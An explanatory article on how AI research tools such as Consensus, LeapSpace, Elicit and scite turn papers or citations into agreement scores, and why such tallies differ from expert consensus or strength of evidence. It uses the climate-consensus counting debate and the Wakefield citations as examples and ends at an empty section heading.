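# AI tools that estimate how strongly research papers support a claim

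## What these tools count, and what it means for a claim to be settled

Several AI tools now search the research literature for papers that bear on a claim and show how many support it. One is Consensus, a search engine for academic papers. A user types a question in ordinary language, and Consensus returns a written summary and a display called the Consensus Meter, which sorts the papers it found into yes, possibly, mixed and no. For the question "Does chess training causally improve academic performance in children?", *Access to Consensus Pro via SMU Libraries* (Tay, 2025) reports 7 papers (41%) as yes, 2 (12%) as possibly, 4 (24%) as mixed and 4 (24%) as no. The meter appears only for certain kinds of question and only when the search finds enough relevant papers. A guide from Clarkson University (2026) gives "Does caffeine improve memory?" as an example of a suitable question.

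Any count or percentage of this kind is an *agreement score*, which shows how many of the papers a tool examined support or oppose a claim. A claim is settled when the evidence is strong enough that further studies are unlikely to overturn it, and the people who work on the question have largely stopped disputing it. An agreement score can be a clue to both, but it measures neither directly, partly because of how the tools produce it.

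### Four steps from a question to a score

The tool first searches its index and selects the papers it will examine. In November 2025, according to Tay, Consensus drew on roughly 200 million papers and summarised at most 10, 20 or 50 of them, depending on the search mode. A paper that the search misses does not affect the score, however good it is.

The tool then gives each paper a stance label, a word or two for the paper's position on the claim. William & Mary Libraries list the same four labels for Consensus that appear in the chess example. A single label leaves out much of the detail in a paper's results. If a trial found that chess lessons raised mathematics marks but did not change reading marks, the whole result would still have to go under one of the four labels.

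Then the tool aggregates the labels by counting them and turning the counts into shares. This step involves two choices that a reader can easily miss. The first is which papers to include in the total. The chess percentages are based on 17 papers, although Tay ran the question as a "Deep" search, which takes in up to 50. The second is how much weight to give each paper. Seven papers out of 17 make 41%, so the meter weighted every paper equally, whatever its size or design.

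The last step is displaying the result, and percentages look more exact than the counts behind them. With 17 papers, changing one label moves the result by about six percentage points. Consensus also shows other information beside its meter, such as the average age of the papers in each group and how often other authors cite them, but a reader who looks only at the headline figure misses it.

The order matters because no later step repairs an earlier one. Perfect labels on a lopsided set of papers still give a lopsided score.

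### Papers, experts and evidence

An agreement score measures only the share of the retrieved papers that agree with a claim, but people also tend to read it as the share of experts who agree or as the strength of the evidence. These three can differ, but they are often high or low together, which is why confusing them does little harm on easy questions.

The chess question shows how the share of papers can differ from the strength of the evidence. "Yes" was the largest group, but none of its seven papers used a study design in Consensus's top tier, which includes randomised controlled trials (experiments that assign participants to a treatment or a comparison group by lot). The top-tier studies were among the more negative results. Tay concludes that the weight of evidence points to no causal effect. That seems right, since the question asks about causes, and a study that merely compares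 chess players with other children cannot easily show whether chess improved their marks or whether good pupils take up chess. This reading depends on Consensus having sorted the study designs correctly, and Tay warns that its AI-made classifications of method may contain errors.

Near-unanimity can mislead in the same way. For "Do certain personality traits influence career success?", Tay reports 16 papers (94%) on yes and one on mixed. The question is so broad that a link between any one trait and any one measure of success is enough for a yes. Buntz (2026), in *Elsevier expands LeapSpace with writing coach and Claim Radar*, reports a similar result from LeapSpace, the publisher Elsevier's research assistant. Its Claim Radar feature found 19 references supporting the claim "AI adoption is accelerating fast" and none against. The tally doesn't define "fast" or show whether the 19 papers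 contain separate measurements or repeat a handful of surveys.

A count of papers can differ from a poll of experts because researchers do not publish in proportion to what they believe. Suppose one laboratory has written 12 of the 15 papers on a treatment, all favourable, while most specialists elsewhere distrust the method and write nothing about it. The score would be at least 80%, but a poll of the specialists would show much less support. A count can also understate agreement when a point is so widely accepted that few papers state it. Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature*, found that about a third of climate abstracts endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming. In surveys they cite, 97–98% of publishing climate experts agreed with that view.

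Expert opinion can lag behind the evidence or run ahead of it. In the early 1980s, most specialists thought acid and stress caused stomach ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren were by then gathering evidence that a bacterium was responsible, but the profession took roughly a decade to accept this. A poll of gastroenterologists in the meantime would have accurately recorded their opinion while being a poor guide to the cause of ulcers.

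### The vocabulary of strong evidence

A paper count doesn't measure how strong the evidence is, so researchers judge that in other ways. The chess question can illustrate the terms, using invented numbers.

An *effect size* is the size of a measured difference or relationship, on a scale that allows comparison between studies. If pupils who had chess lessons score 3 points higher on a mathematics test, and the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores around the average) is 15 points, the effect size is 3 divided by 15, or 0.2. A stance label omits this information, so effects of 0.2 and 0.8 may both become "yes".

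A *meta-analysis* statistically combines the effect sizes of several studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If a trial of 2,000 pupils found an effect of 0.05 and a trial of 50 pupils found 0.6, the combined estimate would normally be much closer to 0.05, whereas counting papers would give the two trials equal weight.

*Risk of bias* is the chance that flaws in a study's design or conduct have pushed its result in one direction. If parents chose whether their children had chess lessons, the children who had them might have got better marks because their parents were keener.

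*Publication bias* is the tendency for positive results to be published more often than null results, which show no effect. For example, if six schools try chess lessons and only the two that see marks rise publish their results, no search tool will find the four null results in the journals.

In a *systematic review*, researchers search for, select and appraise studies using a method they published in advance. If they announce that they will include every randomised trial of chess lessons for children aged 6 to 12, for example, they cannot quietly leave out a trial with an inconvenient result. Many systematic reviews contain a meta-analysis, but sometimes the studies are too different to combine.

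*Precision* is the share of the papers a tool finds, or the labels it assigns, that are correct. *Recall* is the share of all the correct ones that it catches. If a search returns 20 papers, 15 of which are actually about chess and schooling, and 30 such papers exist, its precision is 75% and its recall is 50%. A tool that correctly labels only 4 of 10 opposing papers has a recall of 40% for opposition, and its score will tend to make the claim look more settled than it is.

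### Climate abstracts: the same count by hand

People counted papers for and against a claim well before AI tools did, and the best-known attempt followed the same four steps. For retrieval, Cook and colleagues searched the Web of Science, a database of journal articles, for papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change". They found 12,465 papers and removed those that were not peer-reviewed, were unrelated to climate or lacked an abstract, which left 11,944.

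Two volunteers then rated each abstract independently, seeing only the abstract and the paper's title. The scale ran from explicit endorsement of human-caused warming, with a figure for the human share, to explicit rejection with a figure. Their endorsement ratings differed in 33% of cases at first and in 16% after they had a chance to compare notes. A third person decided the remaining cases. Careful readers often disagreed about what position an abstract takes, even with written criteria and a single well-defined claim.

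In the final count, 66.4% of the abstracts took no position on the cause of warming. The Niskanen Center's *Should skeptics concede the climate consensus* gives the numbers for the rest: 3,896 endorsed human causation to some degree, 78 rejected it and 40 were expressly uncertain. What percentage this makes depends on the total that one divides by. (The 98.0% in the table is arithmetic on those counts.)

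| Abstracts in the total | Number | Share that endorse |
|---|---|---|
| All abstracts rated | 11,944 | 32.6% |
| Those that endorse, reject or express uncertainty | 4,014 | 97.1% |
| Those that endorse or reject | 3,974 | 98.0% |

The well-known 97% figure is in the middle row. It excludes the 7,930 abstracts that took no position, about two thirds of those the volunteers read. The main objection is to this exclusion. The Niskanen Center notes that the consensus falls to 33% when those abstracts are counted, a point it credits to the economist Richard Tol.

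In the original paper, Cook and colleagues argued that scientists write about what is still open, so most papers in a field that has agreed on something won't mention it. Hardly any current geology paper argues for plate tectonics, for example, and a count that treated silence as dissent would make the theory look like a minority view. They also tested the idea by asking authors to rate their own papers from the full text, and 1,200 replied, with ratings for 2,142 papers. Of the papers whose abstracts had expressed no position, the authors rated 53.8% as endorsing human causation. Among all the self-rated papers that took a position, 97.2% endorsed human causation. Only 14% of the authors contacted responded, and they may not be typical, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the silent abstracts concealed a large amount of doubt.

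Tol (2014), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature*, objected that the Cook study's sample was unrepresentative and contained many irrelevant papers, and that its data were of low quality. Cook's team responded in *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2014) that Tol's slightly lower figure came from a calculation error that had added about 300 nonexistent rejecting papers. The *Reply* put the consensus at 97%, give or take one point, and noted that Tol also accepted that the literature "overwhelmingly supports" human causation. Tol's *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016) asked how the study had kept its raters independent of one another and what had happened to abstracts he could not account for. He wrote that clear answers would establish the study as "our best estimate of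 the consensus".

The defenders have much the better case on the substance. Only 78 of the 11,944 abstracts rejected human causation, too few to show a live dispute however the papers without a position are counted. But the objection still applies to the general rule. Leaving out papers without a position is reasonable when there is independent reason to think they agree, and for climate the author ratings and expert surveys provide it. For a suspected side effect of a new drug, silence would more likely mean that nobody had looked. If 200 papers discuss the drug, 12 mention the side effect and 11 of those confirm it, the score is 92%, based on only 12 papers.

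Some AI tools also exclude neutral papers by default, without a survey of authors to support that choice. According to Elsevier's *Research with confidence* (2026), Claim Radar searches for up to 40 relevant sources in Scopus, Elsevier's database of abstracts and citations, and drops the neutral ones before it draws its graph. A user who sees 19 papers for a claim and none against cannot tell from those two numbers how many neutral papers the tool dropped.

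### Which tools label papers, citations or findings

The products also differ in what they label. Consensus and LeapSpace label papers. LeapSpace groups them as supporting, mixed or contradictory, and Elsevier writes in *Claim Radar for Corporate R&D* that the tool "doesn't make the call for you".

Scite labels *citation statements*, each of which is a sentence in which one paper cites another, together with the surrounding text. Denkvitts, Gupta and Srivastava (2026), in *Eliot*, describe scite's categories as supporting, contrasting and mentioning. A scite tally therefore records how later authors wrote about an earlier paper's claim, not how many studies tested it.

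Elicit extracts findings from papers into a table, and users can add their own columns. Denkvitts and colleagues describe it as a tool for the stages of a systematic review. Consensus also has a table view, with columns such as population, methods and sample size, but as of November 2025 Tay found no way to add others. A single chess trial could appear as a "yes" in Consensus, as the target of a supporting citation in scite, and as a row in Elicit giving the number of pupils and the change in their marks.

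## How Consensus, LeapSpace and Elicit sort papers for and against a claim

### What Consensus has to read

A Consensus Meter can only count papers in the company's index. Consensus builds that index mainly from OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two free catalogues of academic papers. Oregon State University Libraries also list the company's own crawl of the scholarly web as a source. In late 2025, the index held about 200 million papers by one count and more than 220 million according to OpenAI's *Consensus uses GPT‑5 and the Responses API* (2025). By comparison, Tay's *A 2025 Deep Dive of Consensus* puts Web of Science at about 100 million records and Scopus at about 90 million.

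Consensus looks larger mainly because it includes more open-access material and preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. UBC Wiki's *Consensus*, a page for librarians at the University of British Columbia, is therefore not quite right to describe the index as 200 million peer-reviewed papers. Users can exclude preprints from the count with a filter.

Consensus also doesn't have the full text of every paper it lists. According to TBPN Digest's *Consensus reaches 5M users with AI-powered academic search engine* (2025), a summary of an interview with co-founder Eric Olson, Consensus indexes open-access papers in full, can search some paywalled papers but sends readers to the publisher to buy them, and has only the abstract where it has no deal with the publisher. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, thinks the publisher deals cover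 a small part of the index and that Consensus therefore works from the title and abstract for most paywalled papers.

How much this matters depends on the field. Open access is common in computer science, high-energy physics and genomics, so Tay expects good full-text coverage there, but much less in the humanities and many of the social sciences. An abstract has room for a study's main result and perhaps one or two others. If a study of 500 graduates measured salary, promotions and job satisfaction, and personality predicted only satisfaction, the abstract might mention only satisfaction. A tool that read only the abstract would then have no basis for labelling the result mixed.

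In reports from Consensus's Deep mode, a document icon with a tick marks the papers that the tool read in full. It's worth checking for this icon before relying on a label. A university subscription doesn't let Consensus use the text of paywalled papers. Consensus supports LibKey, a service that links readers to their library's copies, but the link only lets the reader open the article.

### From 1,500 results to the final few

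Consensus runs a keyword search and a semantic search of its index at the same time. The keyword search uses BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by how often the query's words occur in it, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for the document's length. The semantic search uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces for pieces of text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the search compares the question's embedding with those of the papers.

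Keyword and semantic search compensate for each other's weaknesses. For the question "Do certain personality traits influence career success?", a keyword search would favour papers that use those words. A semantic search could also find a paper about conscientiousness and salary that never mentions "career success". But because semantic search looks for similar meaning, it would also give a high score to a paper on how career success changes people's personalities, which is the reverse of the question.

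The combined search first returns about 1,500 results. Consensus then reranks them by how well they match the question and by "how strong the research is", which it estimates from citation counts, recency and the journal's reputation. In Pro mode, a last pass picks the top 20. Quick mode summarises at most 10 papers and Deep mode at most 50.

Deep mode runs a longer search and shows the user a flow diagram of it. In Tay's example, it ran 20 queries and got 1,004 hits, then found 43 more papers by following citations. Removing duplicates and papers without abstracts cut the total from 1,047 to 714. Consensus then dropped 141 for low relevance and selected the top 50 of the 573 eligible papers that remained.

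So the final report drew on fewer than one in ten of the papers that Consensus considered eligible. The diagram doesn't show why the 50th paper got in and the 51st did not, because Consensus doesn't disclose how it reranks. When Tay repeated Deep searches a few minutes apart, the rankings also differed slightly, though the top 10 to 20 papers overlapped strongly. A meter reading therefore applies only to one run of one search, and anyone who quotes it should record the date, the exact question, the mode and any filters.

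### When the meter appears and what its labels mean

The Consensus Meter needs a yes/no question, such as OSU Libraries' example, "do people really prefer robots with human features?" According to OSU Libraries, it also needs at least five papers that directly answer the question. With only five papers, each is worth 20 percentage points, so a display of 80% yes could mean that four of the five papers answered yes.

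A missing meter is weak evidence about whether the claim is disputed. The user may have asked a "how" or "which" question, or the search may have found only four suitable papers, which could happen even with a well-established claim in a small field.

The yes/no format also pushes users towards broad questions. Clarkson's *Some tips on using Consensus* pairs "Does caffeine improve memory?" with a longer question that compares caffeine with prescription drugs in older adults with mild dementia. Only the short question gets a meter. A doctor would probably care more about the long one, but to get a meter she would have to rewrite it as something like "Does caffeine improve memory in older adults with mild dementia?" That drops the comparison with drugs and may still leave too few papers. Asking about caffeine and memory in general is the easiest way to get a full meter, but the result mixes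 students with patients and single doses with lifelong coffee drinking.

Of the four labels, "yes" and "no" are fairly clear, at least when the question is clear. "Possibly" and "mixed" are harder to interpret, and Tay asks what they mean, since they are the tool's judgments and not conclusions that the papers report. A natural reading is that "possibly" marks a tentative result in favour, and "mixed" marks a paper whose results point in different directions. On that reading, a small pilot study with an encouraging result would be "possibly", and a large trial that found a benefit for men but not for women would be "mixed".

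How a reader treats the middle labels can change how much support a claim appears to have. If a meter shows 20 papers, with 9 on yes, 5 on possibly, 2 on mixed and 4 on no, one person could report that 45% support the claim, while another could include the "possibly" papers and report that 70% lean towards it. The safest course is to give all four counts and open a few of the papers in the middle groups to see what put them there.

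Old screenshots need care because the labels have changed. A guide on Bildungsportal Sachsen, a German education portal, lists only yes, possibly and no. Its instructions include turning on a "Synthesize" switch, so it probably describes an older version of the product. With only those labels, a paper with split results had to be put in one of the three groups or left out of the count. The share of yes may therefore differ between an old screenshot and a new one because of the added label rather than new research.

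### Reading "94% yes"

Tay's question about personality and career success, with 16 papers on yes and one on mixed, shows what the numbers in the meter count.

The total of 16 is a count of papers, so a survey of 200 graduates adds one, and so does a review that combines 80 earlier studies.

The 94% is 16 divided by 17, so it is a share of only the papers that got a label. Tay ran his examples in Deep mode, where Consensus could have used 50 papers. The meter may have a lower limit, since the software marketplace SoftwareOne's listing for Consensus says it analyses the first 20 relevant results. If that limit also applies in Deep mode, three of the 20 papers didn't get a label, perhaps because they didn't answer the question directly. If it doesn't apply, as many as 33 papers could have been left out. In either case, it would be wrong to describe the result as "94% of the research".

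The meter's averages for each group, which also cover journal rank, are more useful for large groups than for small ones. The averages for "yes" come from 16 papers, but those for "mixed" come from only one. If that paper is from 2023, a reader may conclude from that one date that doubts about personality are recent.

Tay reports that Consensus marked three of the 16 "yes" papers as "tier one", which he defines there as randomised controlled trials. Elsewhere in the same article, he uses a wider definition that includes systematic reviews and meta-analyses. The three papers are more likely to be reviews or meta-analyses, because researchers can't randomly assign people a personality. They could randomly assign some people to a course meant to make them more conscientious, but few studies do this and follow careers for long enough. If the three are reviews or meta-analyses, they may summarise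 studies that show only a link between personality and success, which isn't enough to answer yes to a question about whether personality influences success.

Splitting the question would give a user a better idea of how settled the matter is. "Is conscientiousness associated with higher salary?" covers one trait and one outcome, so a paper linking extraversion to job satisfaction would no longer count as a yes. The share of yes answers might well fall, but it would be easier to interpret.

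### The percentages are not weighted by quality

Tay writes that the Consensus meter does not weight papers by quality or sample size, though some descriptions give the impression that better studies count for more. AI Central Resources, a directory of AI tools, for example, describes a bar that shows a "weighted consensus" based on the number and quality of the papers.

The 94% is the number of yes papers divided by the total, which supports Tay. If the three tier-one yes papers had counted double, the yes share would have been 95%, or 90% if the mixed paper was also tier one and counted double.

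The chess result is a better test than the small gap between 94% and 95%, because its tier-one papers were all outside the yes group. Counting those papers double would have lowered the yes share to 37% or less, but the meter showed 41%. Rounding could mask a very slight weighting, but a weighting that small would make no practical difference.

The mistaken idea that the Consensus meter weights papers by quality probably comes partly from its display. Since early 2025 the meter has shown signs of quality next to its counts. Le Roy (2025), in *Consensus.app now has a consensus meter*, reported that the new version gave details of method, recency, journal and impact for each position. These details are for the reader to use and don't affect the percentages, though a reader could easily assume they do. The bar is the same whether the yes papers include ten trials or none.

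Consensus uses citation counts and journal reputation when it reranks search results, so these signals help decide which papers enter the count. Each paper that enters then has equal weight. If a much-cited survey and a new trial in a minor journal are equally relevant, the survey is more likely to reach the final 20, unless the recency bonus makes up the difference. A user therefore can't assume that the selection step has accounted for quality, especially as citations and journal rank are weak guides to how well a study was run.

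Filters are a partial remedy. Consensus lets users restrict a search by study design, minimum sample size and field, among other things. A user could run the same question without filters and then with only randomised trials and systematic reviews, and compare the two meters. This would show whether the answer changes when weaker designs are excluded, though it is cruder than weighting and depends on the tool having sorted the designs correctly.

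### Changes since October 2025

In October 2025 Consensus introduced Scholar Agent, a system of several AI agents that runs on GPT‑5. According to OpenAI, a planning agent breaks down the question and chooses the next steps, a search agent looks for papers, a reading agent interprets them one at a time or in batches, and an analysis agent puts the answer together. Consensus uses the system in its Pro and Deep modes.

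For someone reading the meter, the most important change may be where the papers come from. The search agent looks through the main index, the network of citations between papers and the user's private library. Users can also upload papers. OpenAI's article doesn't mention the meter, so it doesn't show whether the meter can count papers from a private library. If it can, two people who ask the same question could get different percentages because one of them had saved a folder of favourable studies. It is safer to run a question from a fresh account, or at least to check the list of papers for one's own uploads.

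The article also reports that GPT‑5 did better than GPT‑4.1 and two rival models in Consensus's own evaluations. Those tests measured how reliably the model used its tools and kept to a plan, so they don't show whether GPT‑5 is better at telling a "yes" paper from a "mixed" one, which the meter depends on. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result, since Consensus is its customer.

Tay wrote his reviews as Consensus was announcing Scholar Agent, and his Deep searches still produced a meter with four labels. Clarkson's tip sheet, dated July 2026, describes the same yes, mixed, possibly and no display for a yes/no question, so neither the labels nor the kind of question that produces the meter seem to have changed in the months between. The evidence on weighting is older, from November 2025, but anyone can repeat the check on a current meter by dividing each label's count by the total.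 If the results match the percentages on the screen, the meter is still counting every paper equally.

People can also now use Consensus without visiting its website. Anthropic lists a connector that lets its assistant Claude search Consensus. In June 2026 the listing named six tools, which cover searching, fetching full text, and creating, finding and continuing threads. None of them provides a meter. An assistant with this connector could still write "80% of studies support this", but it may have labelled and counted the search results itself. That would be a different measurement from the Consensus Meter, with different labels and perhaps only ten papers. A user can check the percentage by asking for the list of papers, the label for each one and the passage behind each label. If the assistant can't supply these, the percentage is of little use.

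### LeapSpace: a tally for each claim in a draft

Consensus starts from a question, while LeapSpace can start from text the user has written. Elsevier launched LeapSpace in January 2026 and added agent features, including Writing Coach and Claim Radar, on 25 June. According to R&D World, a trade publication, LeapSpace draws on more than 20 million full-text articles and books and roughly 100 million Scopus records.

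Writing Coach is a private drafting space where the user writes or pastes text. The tool splits the text into separate claims and searches the literature for each one. It then tags each claim as supported, mixed or contradicted, and counts the references for and against it.

Splitting a sentence into claims can change what the tool tests. Consensus does not have this step, because the user writes the question. Suppose a draft contains the sentence "Because companies are adopting AI so quickly, most of them will see a return within two years." It contains three claims: that adoption is fast, that most companies will see a return within two years, and that the first will cause the second. A tool might find good support for fast adoption and some support for returns but never test the link between them, so the draft would show two supported claims and no evidence for its argument. Comparing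 the list of claims with the original sentences before looking at the tags can help users catch such omissions.

"Mixed" can also mean two different things in this product. Elsevier's label for a reference applies to one paper, which may contain results on both sides. The tag in Writing Coach applies to the claim as a whole, which could be mixed because the papers disagree, even if each paper is clear. R&D World's article doesn't give the rule for turning a tally into a tag. Nineteen references for a claim and none against would presumably make it "supported", but 15 for and 4 against might make it "supported" or "mixed". Readers can learn more from the tally than from the tag, and more still from the references.

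Cameron Ross, who runs generative AI for Elsevier's corporate customers, demonstrated the tool on a draft about the return on investment in AI. It picked out a claim about AI adoption and found roughly two dozen references, which Ross could sort into those for and those against. If this was the search that found 19 references for fast adoption and none against, about five were on neither side. Claim Radar's graph would have left out any of these that were neutral by default.

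Ross told R&D World that he always wants to "zoom into the outliers", meaning the papers that contradict a claim. When the tally shows none, the user can search for the opposite claim, for example "AI adoption is slowing". If the tool finds papers it didn't show before, the first search didn't represent the literature fairly. This check matters more for a tool that starts from a draft, because writers tend to phrase claims in the terms their own side uses.

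The choice of sources also limits which claims the tool can test well. LeapSpace covers scholarly literature, not news. It updates daily, but a new figure appears only after publication in a journal, book or conference proceedings. The same R&D World article opens with a software vendor's finding that the use of multi-agent systems had grown by 327% in under four months. LeapSpace would have no direct evidence about that growth until researchers wrote about it, which could take a year or more. This delay hardly matters for claims about heat waves or blood pressure, but for a claim about how fast companies are adopting AI, all 19 references could describe an earlier stage.

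In Elsevier's own survey of 556 people, 97% reported that its tools saved them time. That may well be true, but the figure doesn't measure whether the tool correctly sorts references for and against a claim.

### Elicit: evidence tables that the user counts

Users who want an agreement score from Elicit's table have to decide for themselves what to count. This takes longer, but it lets them see and change the definitions, which Consensus and LeapSpace set in advance.

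Like Consensus, Elicit searches mainly open sources such as OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and Tay notes that it has the same limits on full text. But in late 2025 it was the only tool Tay knew of that could use a university library's subscriptions directly when processing papers, through a browser extension. Users can also upload articles. In a field with many paywalls, Elicit may therefore be able to process the full text of papers for which Consensus has only the abstract.

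The next step is screening, where the user sets criteria for which papers belong in the review. Someone studying conscientiousness and pay might require that each study measure conscientiousness with a questionnaire, report actual salary and follow adults in paid work. Elicit checks each paper against these criteria and recommends whether to keep it, but the user can overrule the recommendation. Any later percentage is calculated out of the papers that are kept. Consensus similarly judges whether a paper directly answers the question, but the user doesn't write the criteria.

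The papers that pass become the rows of the table, and users add a column by describing the information they want. Elicit fills in the cells and shows supporting quotations from each paper, so users can compare its answers with the authors' words.

To build a tally, the user adds a column called "direction of effect" with a precise instruction. For this question, it could read: "Did people with higher conscientiousness earn more, earn less or show no clear difference? If the paper does not report salary, answer 'not reported'." The table below shows possible results for five invented papers.

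| Paper | People | Direction of effect | Supporting quotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,400 | Earn more | "Conscientiousness predicted higher salary ten years later." |
| B | 310 | Earn more | "Conscientious graduates had higher starting pay." |
| C | 150 | No clear difference | "The association with salary was not significant." |
| D | 900 | Earn less | "With hours worked held constant, conscientious managers earned less." |
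| E | 620 | Not reported | "We measured career success as satisfaction with one's career." |

Two of the five papers found that conscientious people earn more. That is 40% of all the papers, or 50% of the four that reported salary. The second figure answers the question better, because paper E did not report pay. Under the broad question about personality traits and career success, paper E could easily have counted as a "yes", so the wording of a question or a column can change a score considerably.

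Paper C's result was not statistically significant, which means chance could plausibly have produced it, and with only 150 people a real but modest difference could go undetected. "No clear difference" is therefore a fair label, but "no effect" would be too strong. If the column had offered only "yes" and "no", paper C would have counted as evidence against the claim.

Paper D shows why the quotation matters. The conscientious managers earned less only after the researchers adjusted for hours worked. If conscientious managers work longer hours, they may still earn more in total, and the paper might report this in another table. Whether the paper belongs under "earn more" or "earn less" depends on which comparison the user cares about. The user has to choose one comparison, write it into the instruction and apply it to every paper. Otherwise, some rows of the tally will compare annual pay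 and others will compare pay for equal hours.

Many papers also report several results, while the table has one row for each paper. A study that measured salary after one, five and ten years could find a different direction of effect each time. The user can ask for the longest follow-up, the outcome that the researchers named as their main one, or a separate column for each period. The user should choose before seeing the results, because choosing afterwards makes it easy to pick the version that suits their argument.

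A user can then add columns for details that a stance label leaves out, the most useful being effect size, study design and data source. The data source can show that two papers analysed the same national survey and so aren't independent evidence. Effect sizes may also make a tally unnecessary, because a range such as "between 1% and 6% more pay" is a better answer to the question than a count of papers.

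The extraction can be wrong. A quotation makes an error easier to find but doesn't guarantee that the cell is correct, and it can come from the wrong part of a paper. Users can check every cell in the direction column if the table is short. In a longer table, the rows that oppose the claim and those marked "not reported" are worth checking first, because mistakes there are easy to overlook and directly change the score.

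Elicit does not appear to offer an agreement score. In November 2025 Tay described the Consensus Meter as one of the features that set Consensus apart from similar tools, including Elicit. So if a report includes the claim that "Elicit found 78% agreement", the report's writer or another AI system probably did the counting from Elicit's table. A reader can ask for the table and the instruction behind the column, and use them to repeat the count, which is harder to do with a Consensus Meter. Consensus does colour each citation in a Deep report by its label, and it provides a table of claims and evidence. But when Tay clicked on the details of a citation to a full text, it did not take him to the passage the tool had used.

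### The tools side by side

The entries for Consensus and Elicit describe the products mainly as of November 2025, and those for LeapSpace as of mid-2026.

| Tool | Unit labelled | Number of papers | Text read | Labels | Visible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus Meter | A paper, judged against a yes/no question | At least 5; searches summarise up to 10, 20 or 50 | Full text if open access or under some publisher deals; otherwise title and abstract | Yes, possibly, mixed, no | List of papers, counts, details for each group, full-text icon in Deep reports |
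| LeapSpace Writing Coach | A claim in the user's draft | About two dozen references in one demonstration | Draws on full-text articles and books and on Scopus abstracts | Supported, mixed, contradicted | References and a tally for each side |
| LeapSpace Claim Radar | A paper, judged against a claim | Up to 40 | Scopus records, which hold abstracts | Supporting, mixed, contradictory; neutral papers left out by default | Graph and references |
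| Elicit table | A finding extracted from a paper | Depends on the user's search and screening | Abstracts, open full text, uploads and some library holdings | Whatever the user defines in a column | A cell for each finding, with supporting quotations |

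## How scite labels citations, and how accurate the labels are

Consensus, LeapSpace and Elicit look for papers that bear on a claim, whereas scite starts from one paper and shows what later authors wrote when they cited it. An ordinary citation count rises by one whether the citing study confirms the paper's result or fails to repeat it. Nicholson, Mordaunt and colleagues (2021), who include scite's founders, built scite to separate the two cases.

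### From a full text to a label

Scite needs the full text of the citing paper because abstracts seldom contain citations. It gets texts through agreements with publishers and from open sources such as preprint servers, according to *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index* (Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown, 2023). That paper, by three university librarians, is the main outside test of the tool. By 2021, Nicholson and colleagues had processed more than 25 million full-text articles and labelled over 880 million citation statements, about 35 per article.

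In each paper, scite finds the in-text citations, such as "(Stein et al., 2002)" or "[87]", and extracts the sentence containing each one and the sentences before and after it. It also matches each citation to an entry in the paper's reference list, and that entry to the cited paper's record. If either match is wrong, even a correct label appears on the wrong paper's page.

The resulting tally counts statements, so an article that cites a paper four times can add four to it, while another citing article can add none. Stacy Brody's library review *Scite* (2021) gives the example of a guideline on search strategies, for which scite listed 835 citing publications but only 590 extracted statements, so at least 245 of those publications contributed no statement.

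A deep learning model, a neural network trained on examples that people had labelled, then assigns the label. *Are Citation Counts Meaningful?*, a George Washington University library post, reports that the training set contained 43,665 citation statements, labelled by trained annotators with experience in various sciences. Scite shows a confidence level with each label and lets users flag mistakes.

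### What counts as support

Scite's annotators labeled a citation as supporting or contrasting only if the citing statement gave a scientific reason, usually a new result that agreed or disagreed with the cited paper. Praise or criticism alone did not count. The 2021 paper illustrated the rule with five examples, which scite's founders reprinted in *Reply to Bakker et al* (Rife, Nicholson and colleagues, 2025), their response to the librarians.

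| What the citing authors wrote | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Their cell clones showed abnormalities similar to those in earlier work, though to a lesser extent | Supporting | New data that agree |
| They found no group differences in the activity of the amygdala (a brain region involved in emotion), in contrast to three earlier studies | Contrasting | New data that differ |
| The amygdala is a key structure for processing emotion | Mentioning | Background only |
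| One set of published findings is "consistent with" another | Mentioning | A link between other people's results, with no new data |
| Wakefield's article on vaccination and autism is "now-discredited" | Mentioning | Criticism with no new evidence |

Like Consensus's labels, scite's don't show the size of an effect, so the weaker result in the first row still counts as support.

In the contrasting example, the three earlier studies showed angry faces to anxious adults "when awareness was not restricted". This wording implies that the new study did restrict awareness, perhaps by showing the faces too briefly for people to notice them. If so, both results could be correct, and the difference between them would be evidence about the role of awareness. A reader who sees only the label might think the new study failed to replicate the earlier ones. Because the sentence cites three papers, one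 new result can also add a contrasting citation to each paper's tally.

The rule itself is somewhat loose. In their reply, Rife and colleagues say the test is whether new evidence supports or contrasts with a claim, but the passage they quote from the 2021 paper also includes "presentation of a theoretical argument against or agreeing with the cited paper". A philosopher's refutation of a paper, made without collecting any data, would seem to count as contrasting under the second wording but not the first.

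### Labels belong to citations, not claims

Most papers make several claims, and a supporting citation may concern any of them. For example, the chess trial raised mathematics marks but not reading marks. A later study that also found no change in reading would give the trial a supporting citation without offering any evidence that chess helps anyone. If a paper's main result is that chess has no effect, many supporting citations are evidence against the claim that chess has an effect.

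So a scite tally cannot replace a Consensus Meter reading. To judge a claim with scite, a reader has to find the main papers that make it, open the statements about each paper, and keep the statements that concern the claim. Two of the amygdala papers in the table appear in both a contrasting and a mentioning example, because one sentence disputes one of their findings and the other cites them for background.

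Readers who rely on scite's labels alone can miss how heavily a paper has been criticized. In 1998, Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper that suggested a link between vaccination and autism, and the journal later retracted it. In March 2021, GWU found more than 1,000 statements about the paper in scite, which labeled 2 as confirming, 7 as disputing (now called "contrasting") and almost all the rest as mentions. GWU compares this with a 2019 analysis by Suelzer and colleagues, which found that 838 of 1,153 works citing the paper (73%) did so negatively.

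Scite's rule explains much of this gap. Most papers that cite Wakefield today describe a scandal and contain no new data on vaccines. Even a study with such data may not get the label. For example, a study of half a million children could cite Wakefield in its first paragraph as the source of the worry, then report several pages later that it found no link. The passage that scite extracts from the first paragraph would contain no evidence either way.

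The 7 disputing statements make up less than 0.7% of the total, slightly below the average for scite's whole database, so by that measure one of the most notorious papers in medicine looks ordinary. The ratio of 2 confirming to 7 disputing statements is much more informative, because supporting statements normally outnumber contrasting ones by about eight to one.

### Why contrasting citations are hard to count

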